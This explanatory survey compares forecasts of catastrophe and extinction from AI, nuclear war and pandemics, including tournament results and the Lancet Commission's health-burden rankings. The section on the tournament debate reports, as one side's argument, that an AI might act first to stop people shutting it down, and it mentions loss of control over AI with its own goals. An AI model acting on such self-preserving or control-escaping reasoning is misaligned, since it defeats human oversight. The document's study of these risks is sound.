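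Many other people have given personal estimates, especially for AI, where the estimate is usually called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei has said 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk about 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10% to 20% and says that any such number is a gut feeling. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his own estimate in 2019, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

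These figures come from people answering different questions. Axios points out that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Most give no date. Aird adds that the estimators had often seen one another's numbers, so ten estimates of "about 10%" may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

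People on a panel can at least answer the same written question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting contests, and 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

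Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online teams, where they could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides argued before revising again. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could revise their answers one last time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process.

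Giving participants a reason to be accurate was harder. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned a few months earlier that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-run events are good proxies for the long-run outcome. The Institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more if they were right.

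Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for listening to the other side, but they can also score well by knowing the group, even if they know nothing about the year 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another. Participants with high scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk. This would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates if reciprocal scores predicted long-range accuracy, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

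### What the forecasters predicted

These are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. Catastrophe means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000.

| Threat | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
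| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar events | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Hadshar writes that they agreed with Ord about the ratios between threats, if not about the absolute numbers, but they agreed only on the order of the threats. Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and his wider definition of catastrophe cannot easily explain why his ratio is so much larger than theirs.

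The pathogen figures have a weaker basis than the others. The Institute's funders worried that discussion could spread dangerous ideas, so participants gave these estimates in a single survey after the tournament, without debate. The table has no row for climate change, although the tournament included climate experts and asked about temperatures and clean technology. Mirror life is also missing, since the scientists' warning came two years later. The Institute asked about "any cause" as a separate question, so that row need not equal the sum of the others.

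The experts gave higher estimates almost everywhere. For single threats, the figures below come from specialists in that threat.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Any cause kills over 10% of humanity | 9.05% | 20% | 2.2 |
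| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Any cause brings extinction | 1% | 6% | 6 |

For threats other than AI, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two or three on very large disasters and by a factor of six or more on extinction. On AI, their estimates were far apart for both.

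Clancy, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, called the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for biological risk and used them to ask whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. Faster science was worth the danger under the superforecasters' figures unless the long-run future had an enormous value, but under the experts' figures, in one version of his model, it was not worth it if the future was valued at more than 100 years of present welfare. A Lancet Commission has since reused the tournament's figures in a study of global health.

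The two groups were closer on spending. Both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. When the Institute asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats, however, superforecasters' post-tournament answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, but not as the threat that deserved the most money overall.

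### Why four months of argument changed so little

Team members who thought extinction from AI unlikely argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also expected people to defend themselves and governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Their opponents answered that AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases and weapons nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once. They argued that a system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to live. They also expected companies and governments to hand control to AI because it would be much more efficient.

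The gap may exist because superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later. The Institute tested this in its closing survey by asking people to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if such AI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

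With the assumption, the experts' figure for 2100 was six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without it, so disagreement about when the technology would arrive explains only a little of the gap. The gap was much smaller for 2200, with the experts' figure just over twice the superforecasters'. The superforecasters seem to have expected any danger to take longer to develop after the technology arrived.

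In 2023 the Institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The two sides again stayed far apart on the risk by 2100, but their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the median member of the worried group gave 40%.

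Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament result has a psychological explanation: participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions where they would never be proved wrong. People who weigh evidence impartially should instead move closer to one another's views when they learn that other informed people disagree. As evidence for this explanation, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

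That pattern suggests bias, but it would also appear if the worried participants honestly believed that AI would be safe until it became very capable. The arguments may also have been too weak as evidence to close the gap. By Bayes' rule, moving a person from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. An argument that participants had already heard, and that clever people would make in either case, is much weaker evidence than that.

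Fatigue was also a factor. Several participants recalled that they had already been participating for months by the time the two sides met, that posting in the forums was optional, and that written comments were a poor way to explore complicated disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### Checking the early forecasts

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

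| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.6 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy,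 which is a good reason to prefer a panel's estimate to one person's.

The AI results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but their own answers limit how far those results justify raising the estimates. Even if they had been certain in 2022 that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 would have been about 1%. To reach the experts' figure, they would also have had to change their minds about what such AI would do, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about that.

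The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about long-run risk, so this result gives no reason to favour either group's figures for 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

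Even the outcome in 2100 may do little to show which group's extinction forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 94%. If humanity does survive, an observer who started out undecided between the two groups would have only very slightly more reason to believe the superforecasters. Only an extinction could provide strong evidence for one group over the other, and nobody would be left to use it.

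### Newer estimates for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel about AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round held in May and June 2026, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. Forecasters answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

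| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median was two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some forecasters thought AI would be involved in almost any future disaster, which makes it hard to separate disasters caused by AI from those that happen in a world full of AI. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right.

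The 10% is conditional on rapid progress and is easy to misquote as an overall forecast. It is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that condition, even though AI had since advanced much faster than those experts expected. The most likely explanation is that the Institute asked different people, in which case the choice of panel affected the result more than four years of evidence did.

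Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

### A lower threshold and much higher figures

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

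The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%.

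Much of the difference comes from the severity threshold. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it met any one of several criteria, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The panel's answers are much closer to those the Institute received when its threshold also included $100 billion of damage.

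The method of averaging also raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament's headline figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. This panel disagreed more about extreme outcomes on severity than on any other subject, so the choice of average could matter a good deal.

The 24 figures cannot be added up, because one disaster could count under several categories. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both of the top two categories. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most experts, and that each person rated only risks in their own field. The study is more useful for comparing AI risks with one another than with nuclear war.

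### Nuclear war by a different measure

Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024) used another threshold, more than 10 million deaths by 2045. Direct deaths alone would exceed that number in the smallest war in the Rutgers famine study. The median estimated probability was 5% among 110 nuclear experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among the public.

The superforecasters' figure does not fit with the one from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any such war would also kill more than 10 million people, so the estimate for that lower threshold should be higher, probably much higher. It was lower, and the five extra years in the tournament question are too few to explain this. The two panels had different members and answered at different times, but a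 threshold 80 times as high should still have made a clear difference in the other direction. Estimates of this kind can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of several, even when skilled forecasters make them.

The network also asked where a nuclear catastrophe would be most likely to start and what might prevent one. Experts put a conflict between Russia and NATO first, at 26%, followed by the Korean peninsula at 20% and India and Pakistan at 19%. The median expert thought that a secure communication network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster said 15%. The two groups disagreed much less about this than about the size of the risk.

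### Who answers, and how the question is put

Every one of these panels depends on whom the organisers could find. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. People who think the idea of extinction is absurd are also unlikely to become experts in it or spend months forecasting it. This selection could raise the experts' figures, although people may equally have joined the movement because they had studied the evidence and found it alarming.

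The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Institute surveyed the public, it asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage. It asked others for odds of "1 in" some number and gave them examples of very rare events for comparison. The second group's answers were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less easily swayed, but the tournament didn't test them this way. Even a much smaller effect, such as a factor of ten, would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' answers.

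Forecasts of very small probabilities are hard to test. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, but no forecaster has a record long enough to show that they can tell one in a million from one in ten thousand. The usual scoring rules also give them little reason to try. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If there is no extinction, the penalty is 0.0001 points for a forecast of 1% and practically zero for a forecast of one in a million, so a forecaster who wanted to win a prize would spend the time on other questions.

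### Ten methods and an argument about them

In 2020, before any of these panels met, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* compared ways of making such estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The researchers also rated ten methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group could use the method) and usefulness for decisions.

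| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how a system could fail) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
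| Weighting experts by past accuracy or reputation | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are themselves informal judgements, but the review gives good examples of what can go wrong. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. The results of such a simple model depend mostly on the inputs its users choose.

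Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended much wider use of structured elicitation. In one of their examples, the risk researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many dismissed the idea. He pointed out that other natural events can be that deadly, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and got them to imagine what such a disease would have to be like. Most then gave useful and fairly similar answers, and only one still thought it impossible. The method drew out knowledge that a questionnaire would have missed. But an interviewer can also strongly influence the answers, and one who pressed the specialists in the other direction might have obtained lower numbers.

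They were more doubtful about giving extra weight to people with good records, because they saw no obvious way to tell how accuracy in short-term prediction relates to accuracy in long-term prediction. The later check on the tournament did not provide one. They also recommended that researchers report how likely something is separately from how confident they are, as the IPCC does. An estimate of 3% for AI extinction doesn't show on its own whether new evidence could easily change it to 0.3% or 30%.

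Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied the same year in a paper that he summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. First, he argued that the probability of an existential catastrophe cannot be studied apart from severity, because it is the probability of the initial event (P₁) multiplied by the conditional probability that the harm then reaches the chosen threshold (P₂). Most of the studies in the review estimated only something like P₁, so they did not measure existential risk even by the reviewers' own threshold, the collapse of civilisation. Estimating P₂ means studying how survivors would cope, which takes different expertise. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a forum post on the exchange, adds that the threshold is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether civilisation could recover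 from the death of 99% of humanity.

Second, Baum argued that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use. The table mostly supports this, except that weighting experts scores poorly on everything. He concluded that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. Finally, he argued that a number matters only if it could change a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

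Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted most of this in a short reply. They agreed that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts because so much existing work was careless. Stating one's assumptions and degree of confidence, for example, takes little extra effort. They also observed that terms like "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgement as well as describe an event, so people who disagree about a probability may partly be disagreeing about what would count as a disaster. They stressed that the right kind of estimate depends on its purpose. A foundation dividing a fixed budget between AI and nuclear war needs at least a rough idea of how the two risks compare.

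## Health-burden modelling: the Lancet Commission of 2026

Public health researchers have long used a common unit to compare diseases that kill with diseases that disable. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health applied that unit to nuclear war, AI, climate change, pandemics and 13 other threats. Its work is the main attempt so far to measure such different dangers on one scale.

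The medical journal *The Lancet* set up the Commission in December 2022. Its chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections as the threats to examine. He did not mention AI. He hoped to publish by the end of 2024, but the work took almost two years longer.

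The Commission defined a threat much more broadly than most assessments of catastrophic risk do. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* gives the definition as "the largest causes of future health loss that are amenable to policy action". This definition covers diseases, habits such as smoking, and social conditions such as poor schooling. According to Europa Press's *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the Commission examined hundreds of candidate threats and kept 17.

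### How amenable DALYs work

A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Someone who dies at 50 and could have expected 35 more healthy years adds 35 DALYs to the population's total. Researchers give each illness a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), so living for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 adds two DALYs. This total is the population's burden of disease.

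IHME forecasts this burden decades ahead, starting from a "reference scenario", which World Health Summit's *Future Health Scenario Platform* describes as the most likely future if recent trends continue. An earlier forecast, *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories*, covered 2022 to 2050 and used trends in income, education, birth rates and exposure to health risks. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the Commission's baseline forecast for 2025 to 2100 is 246 billion DALYs from all diseases and injuries. That is roughly a third of a year of healthy life lost per person per year.

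For each threat, the modellers then constructed a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. The difference in health loss between them is the threat's amenable burden, the loss that policy could still prevent. For example, a disease that will cause 50 billion DALYs whatever governments do has an amenable burden of zero, while one that will cause between 2 billion and 10 billion, depending on policy, has an amenable burden of 8 billion. The measure shows where policy could make the most difference, which may not be where the most harm will occur.

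A threat that may never materialise also needs a probability. In simplified form, the calculation is

amenable DALYs = (p₁ × L₁) − (p₂ × L₂)

where p₁ and L₁ are the chance of the event and the loss it would cause in the worst future, and p₂ and L₂ are the same quantities in the best future. If a war would cost 200 billion DALYs and good policy could cut its probability from 7% to 2%, its amenable burden would be 10 billion. For something that is already happening, such as obesity, both probabilities are 1.

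The results depend heavily on which futures the modellers consider plausible. For climate change, Europa Press reports that warming ranges from about 1.8°C in the best future to 4.4°C in the worst. The IPCC's central estimate for very high emissions is also 4.4°C, well above the 2.7°C that Climate Action Tracker expects under current policies. Critics of extreme emissions scenarios would call the Commission's worst case too pessimistic, and a milder worst case would make the climate figure smaller.

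### What the one-billion cut-off measures

A threat had to pass one billion DALYs by 2100 to count as a "major catastrophic threat", but accounts differ on which DALYs were counted. According to Anderson, Kanem said at the launch that each threat would reach one billion "in the reference scenario". Dockrill instead describes one billion potentially avoidable DALYs, meaning the difference between the best and worst futures.

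The two readings can give quite different answers. Cribb (2026) reports in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* that the Commission's modelling projects 81 million deaths from conventional wars by 2100 under normal circumstances. A cut-off based on the reference scenario would count the health loss from all those deaths, whereas one based on the gap would count only the difference between a plausibly peaceful century and a plausibly violent one.

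The gap is the more likely meaning. The Commission named it as the measure for comparing threats in the description of its method published for the launch, and the ranking was explained the same way at the workshop that afternoon. This meaning also fits the list of 17 threats better. One of them is the collapse of international health aid, and its harm is hard to estimate without comparing a future where it happens with one where it doesn't. Still, Kanem's wording was explicit, and the Commission may have applied both tests.

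### The results

Obesity has the largest amenable burden, 23.1 billion DALYs. Covid-19 cost roughly 500 million, so one billion DALYs equals about two such pandemics and obesity equals about 46. These are the amenable burdens of six of the threats:

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | High body weight, poor diet and too little exercise |
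| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | Better health and slower population growth from more schooling |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | Health loss linked to unequal incomes |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | Potential harm, allowing for its probability |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | Potential harm, allowing for its probability |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | Direct harms such as heat and air pollution |

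The other 11 threats are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing.

Dockrill notes that the Commission calculated each burden separately and that adding them together would count the overlaps more than once. For example, if a man left school early, became obese, developed high blood pressure and died of a stroke at 55, better schooling, a better diet or medication might each have saved him, so his death can count towards three threats. Each figure may be correct for its own threat, but a total could count his death three times.

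Climate change comes last in the table partly because the Commission counted only direct harms it could measure. Europa Press reports that the figure leaves out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, and that the true burden is probably higher. The figure also stops at 2100, although warming would continue to cause harm after that. It therefore gives little weight to low-lying countries that will lose land to the sea over several centuries.

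The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100. This is an average over many possible futures, and the most likely number of deaths is zero. For example, a 4% chance of a war that killed 3.3 billion people would give the same average. The Commission's figures also work out to about 70 lost years per death, which is more than most people have left to live, so a good part of the burden probably comes from illness and injury among survivors.

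The Commission seems to account for probability in some figures but not others. The nuclear and AI figures allow for the chance that nothing happens. Europa Press describes the climate figure as simply the difference between two futures, one of which, with 4.4°C of warming, is unlikely. If the Commission treated obesity the same way, the 23.1 billion is also the difference between two extremes that the world will probably avoid. This uneven treatment would make gradual threats look larger relative to sudden ones.

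### Why nuclear war and AI have their own tier

The Commission arranged its findings as a pyramid. The top level contains the two threats that the Commission thinks could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI. The middle level contains the 15 major catastrophic threats, and the bottom level contains the wider range of risks and causes that affect health.

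A separate tier makes sense because an average hides how these two threats differ from the others. Malicious AI and income inequality have fairly similar burdens in the table, but inequality harms many people every year, while the AI figure combines a high chance of little or no harm with a small chance that everybody dies. Governments can also adjust their policies on inequality as they learn what works, which they could not do after an extinction.

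"Malicious AI" is a misleading name for this category. Cribb quotes the Commission's report as including the use of AI to design pandemic pathogens and bring down governments, but also the loss of control over AI systems that develop their own goals, which requires no malicious person. The list has no separate entry for engineered pandemics. It has one for natural pandemics and puts AI-designed weapons under AI, so a pathogen engineered without AI has no obvious place.

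The Commission had no historical record of extinction to model, so it used other people's judgements. Anderson traces its probabilities to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. Cribb writes that AI experts collectively put the risk at 10%, but Anderson's figures match the tournament's published results.

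The Commission cited the superforecasters' view that nuclear war is one of the few threats that could cause extinction. It also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents are evidence about how easily a war might start, but not about whether anyone would survive it. In the largest war that the Rutgers team modelled, more than a billion people were still alive after two years. Nuclear war's place in the top tier therefore depends mostly on the forecasters' estimate of a 0.074% chance of extinction.

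Kanem described the risk of extinction from these two threats as "non-zero". The risk from asteroids is also non-zero, so the Commission must have set its threshold somewhere above the probability of an asteroid strike. Cribb reports that the Commission called its own conclusion about the two threats "tenuous".

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and mirror life

The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction this century. The arithmetic supports this decision. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave all such natural events together a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If extinction meant losing 328 billion life-years, a figure explained below, the expected loss would be about 14 million life-years. Smaller disasters would add to this, but the total would probably still be far below one billion.

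In *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview summary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Murray groups mirror life with meteors among the exclusions, but the reason given for mirror life is that it was too early to include. Dockrill explains that the Commission thought it could not quantify the danger because nobody has made a mirror organism yet. Cribb reports that the Commission also lacked good enough data for reliable forecasts on plastics, pesticides and heavy metals.

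Leaving a threat out of a ranking has the same effect as giving it a burden of zero. A health minister who sees no mention of mirror life in the list may reasonably conclude that experts consider it minor. Yet the expected loss from mirror life would exceed one billion life-years if it had more than about a 0.3% chance (1 ÷ 328) of causing extinction by 2100. Nobody has good evidence on whether the chance is above or below 0.3%.

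AI, like mirror life, has no record of mass death, but the Commission still gave it a number. One difference is that forecasters had answered a question about AI in 2022, two years before biologists published their warning about mirror life. Which threats the Commission could quantify depended partly on which questions somebody had already asked. A new panel could estimate the risk from mirror life, but its answers might be little better than guesses, and in a table of DALYs they would look as reliable as the figure for smoking. Listing such threats separately, as serious but unquantified, would avoid both leaving them out and making guesses look reliable.

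### What extinction costs in life-years

The following calculation illustrates how these units treat extinction, though it is not the Commission's own method. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If each would otherwise live about 40 more years, their deaths would mean a loss of about 328 billion life-years (8.2 billion × 40). Multiplying this by the probability of extinction gives the expected loss.

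The expected loss from AI is 1.3 billion life-years using the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.4%, and about 9.8 billion using the AI experts' 3%. Both are well below the 23.1 billion for obesity, even though the extinction figures count the whole expected loss and the obesity figure counts only the part that policy could prevent. A government that used life-years alone would put obesity first, whichever group of forecasters it believed.

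Extinction would overtake obesity at a probability of about 7%. Some people who work on AI think the risk is higher. According to Anderson, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. At 10%, the expected loss is 33 billion life-years, which would rank AI first under the same method.

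### Counting people not yet born

The calculation so far leaves out everyone who would have been born if humanity had survived. If 100 million people were born each year for the next 1,000 years, and each lived 70 healthy years, that would add 7 billion life-years for every year of births, or 7,000 billion in all.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, living people only | Expected loss, including 1,000 years of births |
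|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.3 billion | 29 billion |
| 3% | 9.8 billion | 220 billion |
| 10% | 33 billion | 733 billion |

Extinction now exceeds obesity's 23.1 billion in every row. Counting about 63 years of births would reverse the order at 3%, as would counting about 780 years at 0.4%. Health modelling cannot settle the ethical question of whether these lives should count at all.

The comparison is also uneven, because it counts the harm from extinction over 1,000 years but the harm from obesity only until 2100. The obesity figure is about 0.31 billion DALYs a year. If policies adopted now could prevent that much harm every year for 1,000 years, they would prevent 308 billion DALYs, more than the 220 billion for extinction at 3%. The reversal at 3% therefore depends on extinction being permanent as well as on counting future people. Treating extinction as permanent is reasonable, since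 nobody would be left to undo it, whereas later generations could still deal with obesity.

DALYs were designed to count harm to people who exist, so they give strange results when a threat changes how many people there will be. The 246 billion DALYs in the baseline forecast are the illnesses, injuries and early deaths of a continuing population. If everybody died tomorrow, those later losses would not happen. A strict comparison of the two futures would therefore subtract them from the 328 billion, leaving a net loss of 82 billion DALYs, which is about three and a half times the figure for obesity and implausibly low for extinction.

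Education raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Dockrill reports that more schooling reduces the projected burden partly by slowing population growth. Fewer people have less illness in total, so the model counts some of the fall in births as a health gain, even though a smaller population does not make any living person healthier. There are still good reasons to want girls to stay at school and choose how many children to have.

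### Objections to the list

No detailed critique of the Commission appears to have been published yet. The most obvious objection is that obesity and nuclear war don't belong on the same list. Anderson reports that Kanem answered this at the launch by calling the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive" and saying that it covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change.

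Many specialists in health security use the word more narrowly. *Four moral models of global health security* describes a "threat model" that covers outbreaks, laboratory leaks and bioterrorism but excludes chronic disease, because it cannot cause the same sudden disruption. On that view, the Commission has combined emergencies with ordinary public health. But critics object on moral grounds that the narrow model reflects the priorities of rich countries. The Commission's broader list draws attention to harms that fall mainly on poorer countries, such as a collapse in health aid, where sub-Saharan Africa would bear about 70% of the avoidable burden.

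The choice of unit is also open to challenge. In 2024 a different Lancet commission, on investing in health, found that tobacco was "by far" the leading cause of death before the age of 70, according to Health Policy Watch's *World can halve premature deaths by 2050 Lancet Commission reports*. Smoking is on the 2026 list too, but with a smaller amenable burden than obesity, poor education or inequality. The two findings are compatible because obesity causes years of illness as well as early death, and a measure of avoidable loss gives less weight to harm that policy can no longer prevent.

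Murray defends the approach by pointing to what governments can do with it. He told reporters that two findings were striking: the scale of the threats and that "humanity still has the agency to act". The Commission recommends health systems that are ready for many kinds of threat, more investment in new technology, and a permanent monitor to update the assessment. CSIS reports that the Commission wants annual reviews, which would allow it to add mirror life once there is a usable estimate and to replace AI forecasts made before ChatGPT came out.

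## Government and institutional risk assessments

Governments have to decide who should prepare for which disasters and how much to spend, so their assessments focus more on planning than those of forecasters or health researchers. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008. Two private bodies, the World Economic Forum and the Global Challenges Foundation, also issue regular reports. These four assessments cover some of the same threats but differ in whether they give probabilities or rank the threats.

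### RAND's assessment for Congress

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked for help from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that runs an analysis centre for the department. According to Pielke, the assessment came out in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

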